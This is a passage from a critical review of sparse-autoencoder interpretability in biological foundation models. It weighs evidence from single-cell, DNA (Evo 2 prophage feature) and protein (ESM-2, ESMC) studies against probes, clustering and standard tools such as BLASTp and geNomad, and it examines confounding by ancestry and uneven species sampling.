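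Such examples depend partly on which features a researcher chooses. In the largest set of links, from Geneformer, 52.4% of linked feature pairs shared an annotation, compared with 8.5% by chance. But Kendiukhov had picked the starting features for their rich annotations. When he chose them at random from the annotated features, the figure fell to 21.5% in one sample and 26.3% in another, still well above chance.

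Correlations between the genes at the two ends of a link explained less than 1% of the variation in the link's strength, so the links do not simply reproduce those correlations. However, the analysis included only connections strong enough to count as links, so co-expression may still largely determine which features are linked. Between 91% and 95% of the features affected by an ablation (setting a feature to zero) also tended to be active at the same time as the ablated feature.

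Kendiukhov then compared the links with gene-silencing experiments. For the leading genes at each end of a link, he predicted whether silencing one would raise or lower the activity of the other. Because most predicted and observed changes are decreases, many predictions would be correct by chance, so he calculated how much agreement to expect from this imbalance alone.

| Cells and gene pairs | Number of pairs | Correct direction | Expected from the imbalance |
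|---|---|---|---|
| K562, all pairs | 785,087 | 52.08% | 52.06% |
| RPE1 (a non-cancer cell line), all pairs | 816,410 | 56.40% | 56.05% |
| K562, pairs with evidence of direct binding | 3,545 | 56.05% | 55.16% |
| RPE1, pairs with evidence of direct binding | 5,009 | 60.27% | 59.24% |

Across all pairs, the predictions are practically no better than chance, and a link's strength barely correlates with the size of the measured effect. Kendiukhov sees a weak regulatory signal in the last two rows, which include only pairs where other experiments found the first gene's protein bound to DNA near the second gene. He notes that the advantage over chance is up to 30 times larger for these pairs than for the rest. But for K562 the advantage is only 0.89 percentage points, and the standard error with 3,545 pairs is about 0.84 points even if all the pairs are independent, so the true advantage could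 easily be zero.

Relative to chance, the linked pairs appear 2.06 times as often in the binding data and only 1.12 times as often in TRRUST. This supports the objection that TRRUST was a poor reference for the first test, but it is not clear evidence of regulation. The background for the comparison included more than 22,000 genes, many of which are probably silent in K562, and transcription factors bind more often near active genes. Since the links mainly involve genes that are active in these cells, some enrichment would appear even if the model had learned nothing about regulation.

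### More favourable studies

Other groups have reported more encouraging results, though most address a different question. Claye and colleagues tried to distinguish genes that cause a feature to be active from genes that are merely common in cells where it is active. For a cell with a strong activation, they found the most similar cells in which the feature was inactive, copied the activity of one gene at a time from those cells into the original, and measured how far the feature's strength fell. The genes identified this way influenced the features more than genes chosen by an ordinary comparison of the two groups of cells did. This method helps identify genes that affect a feature inside the model, but those genes may not affect anything in a real cell.

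An immunologist also tried to interpret 20 features and 20 neurons from each of two models, scGPT and scVI, without knowing which were which, and could interpret more of the features than the neurons. One scGPT feature, for example, corresponded to the way certain immune cells display fragments of foreign proteins. For nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor enrichment tests found an explanation. A classifier trained on scGPT's features identified cell types with 86% accuracy, compared with 87% for one trained on its neurons, so the SAE made the information easier to interpret but didn't add to it.

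Two 2026 ICLR workshop papers reached similar conclusions. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* describes features for both biological and technical signals in scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. Technical signals come from how a laboratory processed its samples, so they are clear cases of correlation without biological mechanism. Because these signals had separate features, the team could reduce the technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. An earlier version adds that features often failed to combine what different studies showed about a cell type into one general representation.

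The other workshop paper, *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, concerns AIDO.Cell, a model that takes in nearly all human genes at once. About 64% of its SAE features significantly matched a known group of genes in the Gene Ontology, compared with about 34% of raw neuron activations. Both figures come from enrichment tests, so they share those tests' weakness. The project's research log, in *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), also reports that independent component analysis, an older unsupervised method, found components whose annotations were almost exactly as specific as those of the SAE features.

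### What steering can establish

Steering is the strongest evidence that these features do more than describe the data. Schuster (2025), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, reported early on that SAEs could find and steer key biological processes in pretrained single-cell models. *Steering single features* (2026) reports that amplifying a B-cell feature in AIDO.Cell raised the predicted activity of B-cell signalling genes, and reversing the feature lowered it. Amplifying an antiviral defence feature, however, suppressed antiviral genes. A label based on a feature's top genes therefore does not show whether the feature turns those genes up or down.

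The same project tried to turn CD4 T cells into CD8 T cells, another kind of immune cell, by adjusting many features at once. *Steering cell identity* (2026) reports that 81% of the cells moved closer to the average CD8 activation. Several of the features that changed most were related to CD8 cells, such as those for killing other cells. But most cells moved only a little, and the predicted activity of CD8A and CD8B, the genes that define the cell type, barely changed. When the project instead adjusted features to make the predicted gene activity resemble that of CD8 cells, 83% of the cells moved further from the average CD8 activation, according to *Latent vs. expression objective* (2026). A cell's activation can therefore move closer to that of CD8 cells without the model predicting CD8-like gene activity.

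Even perfect steering would not show that the model represents how cells work. In the example of genes A and B, a model trained on the snapshots would predict more B when a researcher strengthened its feature for A, whichever gene was the cause. Steering shows that the model uses the association. The earlier version of the first workshop paper called its features "causally related to model behavior", and the later one calls them "functionally related", a change that fits this distinction.

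Steering could provide some evidence of regulation if changing a regulator affected its targets more than changing the targets affected the regulator. *Probing regulatory logic* (2026), also from the AIDO.Cell log, tested this with TBX21, a transcription factor that controls an immune programme in T cells. Strengthening a feature at TBX21's position changed the predictions for three known TBX21 targets about as much as strengthening it at a target's position changed the prediction for TBX21. One would expect this symmetry from co-expression. But the test covered one factor and three targets, and it steered a feature that all four genes share. A more direct test would alter TBX21's own input and measure how the effect spreads.

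These models may still help researchers find regulators. Christina Theodoris, who led the development of Geneformer, says in *Current opinions on large cellular models* that the model identified a previously unknown transcription factor in heart muscle cells, which her team then confirmed with experiments in cells. That work did not use an SAE, and it is compatible with the sceptical view. Regulation often causes co-expression, so a model that has learned only co-expression can still suggest a true regulator to test in the laboratory.

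Features could be used to generate hypotheses in the same way. In Kendiukhov's circuit analysis, about 80% of the links between annotated features connect processes that are not connected in the reference databases. He presents these links as candidates for experiments but warns that many are probably artefacts of genes being regulated together, so they are at most new patterns. A laboratory would also struggle to choose which to test first, because the strength of a link barely predicted the size of the effect in real cells.

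## Whether supervised probes and clustering find the same things

It is hard to say what an SAE added if a biologist could have found the same signal with a probe, a clustering program or a standard bioinformatics tool. Sceptics can point to the ProtSAE experiments, in which a linear probe predicted protein functions much better than an ordinary SAE did. Supporters of SAEs, including Peng and colleagues, object that the probe in such a comparison is trained on labels for what it has to find.

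Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different questions as one.

| Question | What the researcher has at the start | Fair competitors for the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well can we predict a known label? | The label and examples of it | A probe on the same activations, or an existing tool such as sequence search |
| Does a method recover a known concept when it trains without labels? | Labels only for finding and scoring the match | Clusters, principal components, single neurons |
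| Does a method bring up a concept that nobody had named? | No label for the concept | Clustering, motif-finding programs, or a probe for a related outcome followed by attribution |

A result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. An SAE may predict labels less well than a probe but still be better at finding an unlabelled concept. An SAE that recovers genes better than single neurons do may be no better than clustering, and may never find anything new.

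### The Evo 2 prophage feature

DNA models provide the most useful evidence, because two outside groups have tested the same public SAE. Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained it on the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes the model, which Arc trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. For each DNA letter, the SAE turns the 4,096 numbers at layer 26 into 32,768 feature strengths, of which 64 are active on average.

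Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that the team tried several of the model's 32 layers and focused on layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting. Half the training data came from bacteria and archaea and half from organisms such as plants and animals. The features the team named include ones that match known biological concepts, such as protein-coding sequences, transfer RNAs and the parts of genes that encode helices.

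The best-known feature, f/19746, responds to prophages. A prophage is the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria (a phage), inserted into a bacterium's chromosome. The team found the feature by contrastive search. They took stretches of DNA from 100 genomes, each with a prophage in the middle and bacterial DNA on both sides, and looked for the feature whose average strength differed most between the prophage and the bacterial DNA.

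Subtracting each feature's average activation outside prophages keeps the search from picking a feature that is about equally strong everywhere. Suppose three features average 0.8, 0.3 and 2.0 inside prophages and 0.1, 0.3 and 1.9 outside them. The third is the strongest inside prophages, but it is nearly as strong elsewhere, perhaps because it responds to bacterial DNA in general. The differences are 0.7, 0 and 0.1, so the search picks the first.

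The SAE was trained without labels, but this search used prophage locations labelled by geNomad, a standard program for finding viral DNA. The same subtraction on Evo 2's raw activations would have produced a simple supervised probe. The result therefore shows that the dictionary contained a prophage feature, but not that a biologist browsing 32,768 unlabelled features would have noticed it.

The Evo 2 team reported that the feature was closely associated with prophages across bacteria and archaea. In *E. coli*, it was active on the annotated prophages, including a degraded one. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections, and it stayed active when the team scrambled the spacers. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and had not just memorised phage sequences. But the feature can therefore also respond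 to a sequence because of where it lies, even if the sequence is not viral.

Some of the feature's strongest activity outside known prophages was near genes for integrases and invertases, enzymes that insert or flip pieces of DNA. The team saw this as a sign that such features could improve genome annotation and help researchers find unexplored biological systems. But other kinds of mobile DNA also carry these genes, so the regions are only candidate prophages.

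### How the feature did on 80 genomes

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes in which experts had marked 386 prophages. In some genomes, the feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others, it was noisy throughout or active in a few places unrelated to prophages.

To put a number on this, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

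MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for random guessing, and −1 for a detector that is always wrong. It suits prophages because they make up a small part of most genomes. Suppose 20 of a genome's 1,000 segments are prophage. A detector that never reports a prophage is right 98% of the time but useless, and by convention its MCC is 0. A detector that reports 20 segments, 14 of them correctly, is right 98.8% of the time, and its MCC is (14 × 974 − 6 × 6) / (20 × 980), or about 0.69. MCC therefore separates the two detectors much better than accuracy does.

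Lindsey and colleagues compared the feature with classifiers that they had trained on labelled phage and bacterial DNA. The raw output of all these methods is noisy, so they adjusted it for each genome's background level, smoothed it, merged neighbouring hits and dropped short ones. This processing alone raised the Evo 2 classifier's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. They also ran existing prophage finders. These are some of the average scores:

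| Method | Mean MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad (similarity to known viral genes plus a neural network) | 0.794 |
| PHASTER (similarity to known phages) | 0.786 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Classifier based on ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller DNA model | 0.658 |
| Evo 2 feature f/19746 | 0.636 |
| Classifier based on megaDNA, a model trained only on phages | 0.609 |
| PhiSpy, another prophage finder | 0.585 |

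A single feature, which needed labels only for its selection, scored within 0.044 of a neural network trained for the task and beat some classifiers and at least one established program. geNomad, which supplied the labels used to select the feature, did much better and is the better choice for finding prophages. The test may somewhat overstate the existing tools' performance, since developers of prophage finders have long used much of this reference set, and PHASTER's own developers annotated 23 of the prophages.

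Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons for the feature's uneven performance. Evo 2's training data may include too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or the model may spread the prophage signal over several features. Training a classifier on a handful of features instead of one would be an easy way to check the second explanation.

Supervised methods can also find things that are missing from the reference data. Outside the annotated prophages, Lindsey and colleagues' classifiers flagged 305 regions on which at least two models agreed. After reviewing the genes in each region by hand, the team judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest had only weak signs of phage genes or were other kinds of mobile DNA. The 22 likely phages are extensions, the same grade of result that the Evo 2 team hoped to get from the feature.

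Probes need controls too. In a simpler test with equal numbers of phage and bacterial segments, a linear probe on Evo 2 scored 0.974 for segments of 8,000 letters. A probe on a copy of Evo 2 with random weights scored 0.704, so a probe can detect much of the difference between phage and bacterial DNA without using anything the model learned.

### Other tests on DNA models

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, tests SAE features of Evo 2 against many more concepts, using 55 kinds of annotation in the human genome. The features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations for 42 of the 55, and for 26 of those the F1 score was above 0.7. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved the recovery of human annotations.

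This is good evidence that SAEs recover concepts better than raw activations do. If the benchmark compares single SAE features with single embedding dimensions, part of the difference may come from the size of the SAE's dictionary, as in Simon and Zou's comparison with neurons. Such a comparison also would not show that an SAE does better than clustering or a probe, which combines all the dimensions.

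When the label is known, supervised methods generally do better. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) looked for antibiotic-resistance genes using the same layer and SAE. They paired each of 2,229 resistance genes with another gene from the same genome, of similar length and with a similar share of the letters G and C, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting those properties. On genomes held out from training, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.888, and a probe that learned which positions to weight most reached 0.977.

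They also found SAE features that were more active on genes for resistance to macrolides, a family of antibiotics, than on other resistance genes. But they chose the features and showed the difference on the same data, so the features are only candidates. They judged the SAE less consistent than the probes, but add that the comparison was not like-for-like, because the probes were trained on the target data and the SAE was not. Goodfire also chose a supervised probe on Evo 2 to predict which human genetic variants cause disease.

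*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) tests ways to filter out structural variants that detection programs report but that do not exist. Structural variants are large changes in a genome, here insertions and deletions of at least 50 letters.

| Filter | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition network (ResNet50) | 95.9% |
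| Random forest on 15 simple measurements | 95.7% |
| No filter | 93.8% |
| Neural network on SAE features | 92.4% |
| Threshold on SAE features linked to false reports | 91.1% |

Both SAE filters gave a worse F1 score than using no filter, which scores well here because 8,968 of the 10,159 reported variants in the test set were real. The random forest removed 47% of the false reports and lost only 1.6% of the real variants.

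However, the methods did not have the same information. The random forest used measurements such as how many sequencing reads supported a variant. The SAE features came from Evo 2's activations on the surrounding DNA sequence, which does not contain read counts. A classifier trained on Evo 2's raw activations would have shown whether the weaker result came from the SAE or its input, but the study's five approaches did not include one.

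The same SAE did recover some biology without labels. One feature was active on deletions of Alu elements, repeats about 300 letters long that occur throughout the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped an Alu element according to RepeatMasker, a program that finds repeats by comparing DNA with a library of known ones. RepeatMasker could therefore have found this group of deletions without Evo 2.

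*Decode-gLM* has the best example of a feature that revealed something nobody was looking for. The project trained SAEs on the Nucleotide Transformer, another DNA model, and found features for more than 100 kinds of functional annotation. One feature matched an enhancer (a DNA sequence that increases a gene's activity) from cytomegalovirus, even though the model's developers had excluded viral genomes from the training data. The researchers traced the signal to contamination in reference databases.

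Laboratories often use this enhancer in engineered DNA, which may be how it got into the data. A sequence search for the enhancer would have found the contamination immediately, and a probe might have too, but there was little reason to run either on data that supposedly contained no viruses. The SAE helped because it checked many concepts at once, including one that should have been absent. This is a useful discovery, though about the databases rather than biology.

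### Protein function from a few measurements

SAEs might be more useful for predicting a known property when there are very few labelled examples. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, tested this using data from six experiments in which other laboratories had measured how well thousands of variants of a protein worked. The proteins included a fluorescent protein from jellyfish and a bacterial protein that binds antibodies.

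For each experiment, they fine-tuned ESM-2 on relatives of the protein and trained an SAE with 4,096 features on one layer. They then fitted a linear model to between 8 and 384 measured variants and used it to rank other variants. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured function, averaged over the six experiments, when they chose the training variants at random.

| Measured variants | SAE features | ESM-2 activations | ESM-2 output scores |
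|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The SAE is slightly ahead at every size. With eight variants, results for a single experiment typically varied by 0.15 or more from run to run, much more than the SAE's average advantage. The jellyfish protein accounts for two thirds of the advantage at 24 variants.

All the variants in an experiment come from one protein, so homology can't be controlled for in the usual way, by keeping related proteins out of the test set. Tsui and colleagues instead used four harder tests. The model had to predict the effects of unseen mutations, mutations at unseen positions, combinations of more mutations than it had trained on, or variants that were better than the natural protein. Across all tests and sizes, the SAE beat both ESM-2 baselines 58% of the time. In the tests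 with unseen positions or more mutations, it did so 69% of the time. None of the methods could reliably rank the variants that were better than the natural protein.

Tsui and colleagues think the SAE helps because it concentrates the useful signal in fewer inputs, which makes a linear model less likely to fit noise. The largest 5% of the weights accounted for about 38% of the total variance for the SAE and 28% for the ESM-2 activations. Their explanation is plausible, but other ways to compress the activations, such as PCA, might help as much. The comparison also doesn't include a model that uses only the amino-acid sequence, or a conservation score from related proteins.

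They also used the SAE to design new variants by strengthening the features that best predicted function. A neural network trained on the laboratory data scored most of the designs. In one experiment, the laboratory had measured every combination of amino acids at four positions, so the designs' true scores were already known. The best of 50 SAE designs in that experiment scored 3.89, compared with 3.61 for the best of 50 random variants. Designs based on ESM-2's activations reached only 1.69, so they were a weak baseline.

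### Enzyme classes and sequence search

Researchers usually guess what a new protein does by sequence search. The standard program, BLASTp, finds the most similar protein whose function is known, and researchers assume that the two do the same thing. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, the enzyme project based on Biohub's protein atlas, compares this approach with SAE features.

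The benchmark contains 4,868 microbial enzymes in 161 classes, grouped by the reaction they speed up. The researchers trained a logistic regression on 80% of the enzymes and tested it on the other 974. Given a list of each protein's 64 strongest SAE features, it classified 78.9% correctly. BLASTp classified 80.5% correctly, and a logistic regression on three-letter fragments of the sequence 57.3%. Adding the strengths of all the features raised the SAE result to 85.6%.

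BLASTp found no match for 123 of the test proteins, which all count as errors, and was right for about 92% of the rest. A sensible biologist would use BLASTp where it finds a match and another method otherwise. This combination would equal the best SAE result if the other method got 50 of the 123 right. The simple SAE list had the correct class among its top five predictions for about 76 of them, so SAE features may be most useful as a supplement to sequence search.

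The controls for homology are weaker than they look, because they use a similarity measure that misses relationships BLASTp can detect. The test set is a random sample, so many test proteins have relatives in the training set. To account for this, the researchers grouped the test proteins by how many three-letter fragments they shared with training proteins. Even in the least similar group, BLASTp had the right answer among its top predictions for 92.6% of the proteins with a match.

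The accuracies for these groups also conflict with the main result. The simple SAE list reportedly has the right class among its top five guesses for 88.5% of all test proteins. But its average accuracy across the groups, weighted by their reported sizes and including proteins without a BLASTp match, is only about 70%. These results cannot both come from the same test, so the claimed advantage for unfamiliar proteins needs to be checked.

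In a stricter test, the researchers left out each of the 60 largest classes in turn and predicted which of seven broad types of reaction its enzymes carried out. Predictions from SAE features were correct 47.7% of the time, and those from sequence fragments 26.6%. The researchers give the chance level as 14.3%, or one in seven. But the types are not equally common, so always guessing the most common one would probably beat 14.3%. The researchers report no BLASTp result for this test.

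The project also lists 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins that may be enzymes. The researchers selected these groups by searching for words such as "hydrolase" in the names of the proteins' Pfam domains. Pfam is a long-established database of protein families, so the list comes from standard annotation, not from an SAE.

### The missing comparisons

None of these studies compares SAE features with clusters of the same model's activations. The table shows which other baselines they used.

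| Study | Probe on the same model's activations | Existing tool or simpler input |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, prophages | Yes, better than the SAE feature | Yes, geNomad and PHASTER much better |
| Guntoro and colleagues, resistance genes | Yes, more consistent than the SAE | No |
| Kalra and colleagues, structural variants | No | Yes, random forest better |
| Tsui and colleagues, protein variants | Yes, slightly worse than the SAE | No |
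| ESMC enzyme project | No | Yes, BLASTp similar overall |

The lack of a probe on ESMC's own activations is especially unfortunate in the enzyme project, because without one we can't tell whether the project's accuracy comes from the SAE or from the large protein model itself. Studies have also used sequence search and family databases mainly as sources of labels, and have rarely compared them with SAEs as ways to find unnamed concepts.

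Clustering would be easy to add. For images, Beattie and colleagues compared an SAE with k-means and other unsupervised methods on ADE20K, a collection of labelled photographs. For single-cell models, independent component analysis did almost as well as an SAE in the AIDO.Cell log. There is no good reason to assume DNA and protein models would be different.

### A fair test

A fair test would give several teams the same genomes, model activations and number of hours with an expert. The concepts they have to find should be real but unknown to them. The organisers could use databases from a few years ago and treat concepts that curators added later as the hidden answers. Any language model that helps to describe the results would also have to predate those additions. Hiding a known label such as "prophage" would not work, because any microbiologist would recognise a prophage.

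One team would browse SAE features, and another would browse k-means clusters of the same activations, with as many clusters as the SAE has features. A third would train a probe for a broader outcome, such as which bacterial strains cause disease, then use attribution to find the DNA responsible. A fourth would work without the model, using sequence search, motif finders and family databases. The teams without a probe should have the same outcome labels to help them decide what to look at first.

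Each team would submit the same number of proposals, perhaps 100. Judges would check each proposal on genomes from bacterial groups that no team had seen, without knowing which team had made it. They would count both the hidden concepts found and the false leads, since a method that produces many of both may take more laboratory time than it saves.

The test would need many hidden concepts. Suppose there are 50, and the SAE team finds 20, the clustering team finds 12, and six of these are found by both. Then 14 were found only with the SAE and six only with clustering. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. With 200 concepts and the same proportions, such a split would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

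The result would favour SAEs if the SAE team found more hidden concepts than the other teams without producing more false leads. If the clustering team did equally well, researchers would have little reason to train an SAE for discovery. If the probe team won, that would suggest starting from an outcome that matters and working backwards, as Goodfire did with Alzheimer's disease. If the fourth team matched the rest, the foundation model would have added little.

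If all the teams miss a concept, the organisers should reveal the label and train a probe for it. If the probe succeeds, the model had encoded the concept but nobody noticed it using the unsupervised methods, which would count against the hope that SAEs can find what nobody has named. If the probe also fails, the model may never have learned the concept, and a different dictionary would be unlikely to help.

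## Whether features track function or ancestry and dataset composition

A fair comparison of discovery methods has to use groups of bacteria that no team has seen, because related organisms share much of their DNA. Shared ancestry also makes single features harder to interpret. A feature that seems to mark a function may mark only a protein family, or a group of species that biologists have sequenced heavily. Arcadia Science (2024), a biotechnology company, points out that public protein databases grew without a plan for covering evolutionary diversity.

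### A zinc-binding example

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proteins bind zinc. One family contains 80 of the binders, and the other 20 come from 20 different families. A feature is active on exactly those 80 proteins. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8, so its F1 score for zinc binding is 0.89. If a researcher keeps only one protein per family, 21 binders remain and the feature is active on one of them. Recall falls to 1/21 and F1 to 0.09.

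The table compares this feature with one that responds to zinc binding itself but misses about one in five zinc-binding proteins, regardless of family. The middle row uses a more common way to thin the data, clustering proteins by sequence identity (the share of aligned positions with the same amino acid) and keeping one per cluster. Here the large family is assumed to split into 12 clusters.

| Proteins in the test | Zinc binders | F1 of the family feature | F1 of the zinc feature |
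|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| One per cluster | 32 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| One per family | 21 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

On the full set, the two features have the same score. Even after clustering, the family feature would pass the 0.5 threshold that Simon and Zou used to count a match.

Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) traces the statistical problem to a 1985 paper in which Joe Felsenstein warned biologists against treating species as independent observations. If 200 species descend from two ancestors and have all kept their ancestor's traits, a comparison of them has an effective sample size of two.

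Arcadia estimated how much this matters for vertebrate proteins. For each family, it calculated each protein's share pᵢ of the total length of the evolutionary tree's outermost branches, and defined the effective number of proteins as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Four proteins with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 count as about 1.2. By this measure, 4.2 million proteins have an effective number of 1.8 million. The true figure may be much lower because the formula uses only relative branch lengths, so 200 nearly identical proteins on equally short branches would still count as 200.

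### Family-specific features in ESM-2

Adams and colleagues investigated which of ESM-2's features belong to particular protein families. They trained TopK SAEs on several layers of the 650-million-parameter model, using one million sequences from UniRef50, a database that keeps one representative of each group of similar sequences.

To classify a feature, they found the Swiss-Prot protein that activated it most strongly and looked up its family in the InterPro database. They then tested how well the feature's activity identified other members of that family. They tried nine activation thresholds, kept the best, and called the feature family-specific if its F1 score on held-out proteins was above 0.7. They had first clustered the proteins at 30% sequence identity, so a feature had to activate on distant relatives to pass.

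One family-specific feature is active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and similar antibiotics, but barely active on similar helices in other proteins. By contrast, a generic feature is active on disordered regions in many protein families.

Family-specific features were most common in certain early-to-middle layers and became rarer in later ones. Features active over long stretches of a protein were also more common in earlier layers. Adams and colleagues suggest that short, specific features may be more useful near the end of the network, where ESM-2 predicts an amino acid. The 2025 review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* concludes that researchers should choose a layer to suit the prediction task.

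The number of family-specific features depends on the SAE as well as on ESM-2, so no single percentage describes how much of ESM-2 is devoted to protein families. Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features when they allowed fewer active features per residue or used a larger dictionary. They suggest that family may be the most important information for reconstructing an activation, so it takes priority when few features can be active.

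The F1 rule also can't separate family from function when the two coincide. If only one family carries out a certain reaction, a feature for its catalytic site will count as family-specific. A feature that marks two unrelated families equally may not count as family-specific, even though it is no more informative about function than a feature that marks one family.

Adams and colleagues also steered family-specific features and found that ESM-2's predictions changed least at the positions that each family conserves. They take this as a sign that the steered sequences keep the family's conserved pattern. But many other changes to ESM-2's activations would probably have a similar effect, because the model is usually most certain at conserved positions.

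### Determinants and markers

A feature that helps predict a property may mark something that causes the property or merely a group of proteins that have it. Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on SAE features to predict four properties: local structure, location in the cell, heat stability, and whether hamster cells used in drug manufacturing can produce a given human protein. For the last three, they averaged each feature over the protein. The probes performed about as well as probes trained on ESM-2's activations, and better in most layers for local structure. The team then examined the features with the largest weights.

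| Where the feature is active | Property it helps predict | Probable relation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part nuclear localisation signals | Location in the nucleus | Cause, since the signal lets the protein enter the nucleus |
| The cleavage site of signal peptides | Location outside the cell | Part of the cause, since signal peptides start export |
| Insect cuticle proteins | Location outside the cell | Marker of a group of related proteins |
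| Water-avoiding residues in the core | Higher heat stability | Plausible cause |
| Glutamine | Lower heat stability | Unclear, may partly reflect species |
| Proline, in an early layer | Helices | Indirect, since proline often occurs at the ends of helices |
| Runs of alanine | Location in the cell membrane | Unknown |

Adams and colleagues rightly argue that if biologists had not known about nuclear localisation signals, the probe would have given them a strong hypothesis to test. But the same method also ranked the cuticle feature among the best predictors of a location outside the cell. Cuticle proteins leave the cell because they have signal peptides, as many other exported proteins do. A high weight in a probe therefore cannot show whether a feature marks the cause of a protein's location or only a protein family found there.

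Heat stability is a harder case because it differs between species as well as between proteins. The data came from the Meltome Atlas, which contains measured melting temperatures for about 48,000 proteins from 13 species. Suppose half the proteins come from a heat-loving microbe and melt at 80 °C on average, and half come from a mouse and melt at 50 °C. If the standard deviation within each species is 5 °C, the variance is 225 between species and 25 within them. Species alone would then explain 225/250, or 90%, of the variance in melting temperature.

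A feature that recognised the microbe's proteins would therefore predict stability very well, but not explain why some of them are more stable than others. Adams and colleagues clustered their training and test sets at 25% sequence identity, which separates similar proteins but not species. Their main finding was that the heat-stability probes relied mostly on simple amino-acid counts, and overall amino-acid composition differs between species. The link between glutamine and lower stability is well known, but much of the evidence for it comes from comparing heat-loving organisms with others.

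Some datasets make it impossible to tell whether a feature tracks function or ancestry. *TemStaPro*, which predicts heat stability using protein language models, gave every protein from an organism the same temperature label. The first two principal components of ESM-2's activations clearly separated the temperature classes. This separation could reflect stability, but a model that represented only the species could produce it too. The Meltome measurements are better for telling the two apart because they also vary within each species.

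All 2,165 proteins in the hamster-cell data were human, so species cannot explain the results, but protein family still could. The feature that best predicted failure was active on an ATP-binding site. Adams and colleagues suggest that these proteins may disrupt the host cell's metabolism by interacting with ATP. The feature may instead mark families that are difficult to produce for another reason, such as size. A laboratory could test whether ATP binding is responsible by mutating the site so that it no longer binds ATP and checking whether the cells then produce the protein.

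### Evolutionary trees in model activations

There is good evidence that biological models represent ancestry, and some of it predates SAEs. Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022), in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, studied MSA Transformer, which takes a whole alignment of related proteins as input, whereas ESM-2 takes one sequence at a time.

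Simple models trained on MSA Transformer's attention values predicted the fraction of positions that differ between two proteins in an alignment, a rough measure of how distantly the proteins are related. In each of 15 protein families, these models explained more than 84% of the variation in this fraction for proteins they had not been trained on. A single model trained on 12 of the families also captured the main pattern in the other three. Attention values from a network with random weights gave far worse predictions, so most of this information came from MSA Transformer's training.

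Lupo and colleagues also found that a model can represent ancestry and still partly separate it from function. Two positions in a protein may change together because they touch in the folded structure, or because a group of relatives inherited both changes. The team generated artificial alignments with and without a shared evolutionary tree, and knew which pairs of positions were truly linked in each. Adding the tree made the linked pairs harder to identify, but accuracy fell two to three times as much for an older statistical method as for MSA Transformer.

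The best-known result in DNA models comes from *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, which Goodfire published in August 2025. According to *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), a partial replication, Goodfire sampled about 5% of the genome of each of more than 2,400 bacterial species and averaged Evo 2's layer 24 activations into one vector per species. It then compared distances between these vectors with distances on an established evolutionary tree.

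| How distance between species is measured in Evo 2 | Correlation with the tree, Goodfire | Correlation with the tree, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, by the angle between vectors | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| By the shortest path through neighbouring species | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| By the angle after a projection trained to match the tree | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The replication found the same general pattern, but its correlations were much weaker. The gap in the last row is larger than it looks, because Goodfire held out about 20% of species, in whole branches of the tree, while the replication measured its correlation on the species it trained on. The replicators suspect that their choice of species weakened the correlations, since the species came from three files of Evo 2's training data and may have covered the tree unevenly. They also had only four and a half days and had to guess some of Goodfire's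 settings.

Neither team used an SAE here. The projection is a supervised probe trained on a known tree, so the result is a recovery of known relationships. It is unclear whether Evo 2 represents ancestry itself or something simpler that varies with it. Related bacteria often have similar proportions of G and C and similar frequencies of short DNA sequences, and these properties would survive averaging over thousands of positions. Repeating the comparison with short-sequence frequencies in place of Evo 2's activations would show how much the model adds.

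### Uneven sampling of species

Ancestry affects a model even more when its training data contain far more sequences from some species than from others. Protein designers often estimate how well a protein will work from the probability that a protein language model assigns to its whole sequence. In *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, Ding and Steinhardt (2024) found that these models systematically assign higher probabilities to proteins from certain species, regardless of the type of protein, largely because databases contain more sequences from some species than from others.

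After accounting for protein type, species explained 26% to 69% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model, according to a summary by Valence Labs, a drug-discovery research group. In design tasks, the bias pulls new sequences towards those of well-represented species. This is a particular problem when the goal is to keep the unusual adaptations of organisms from extreme environments.

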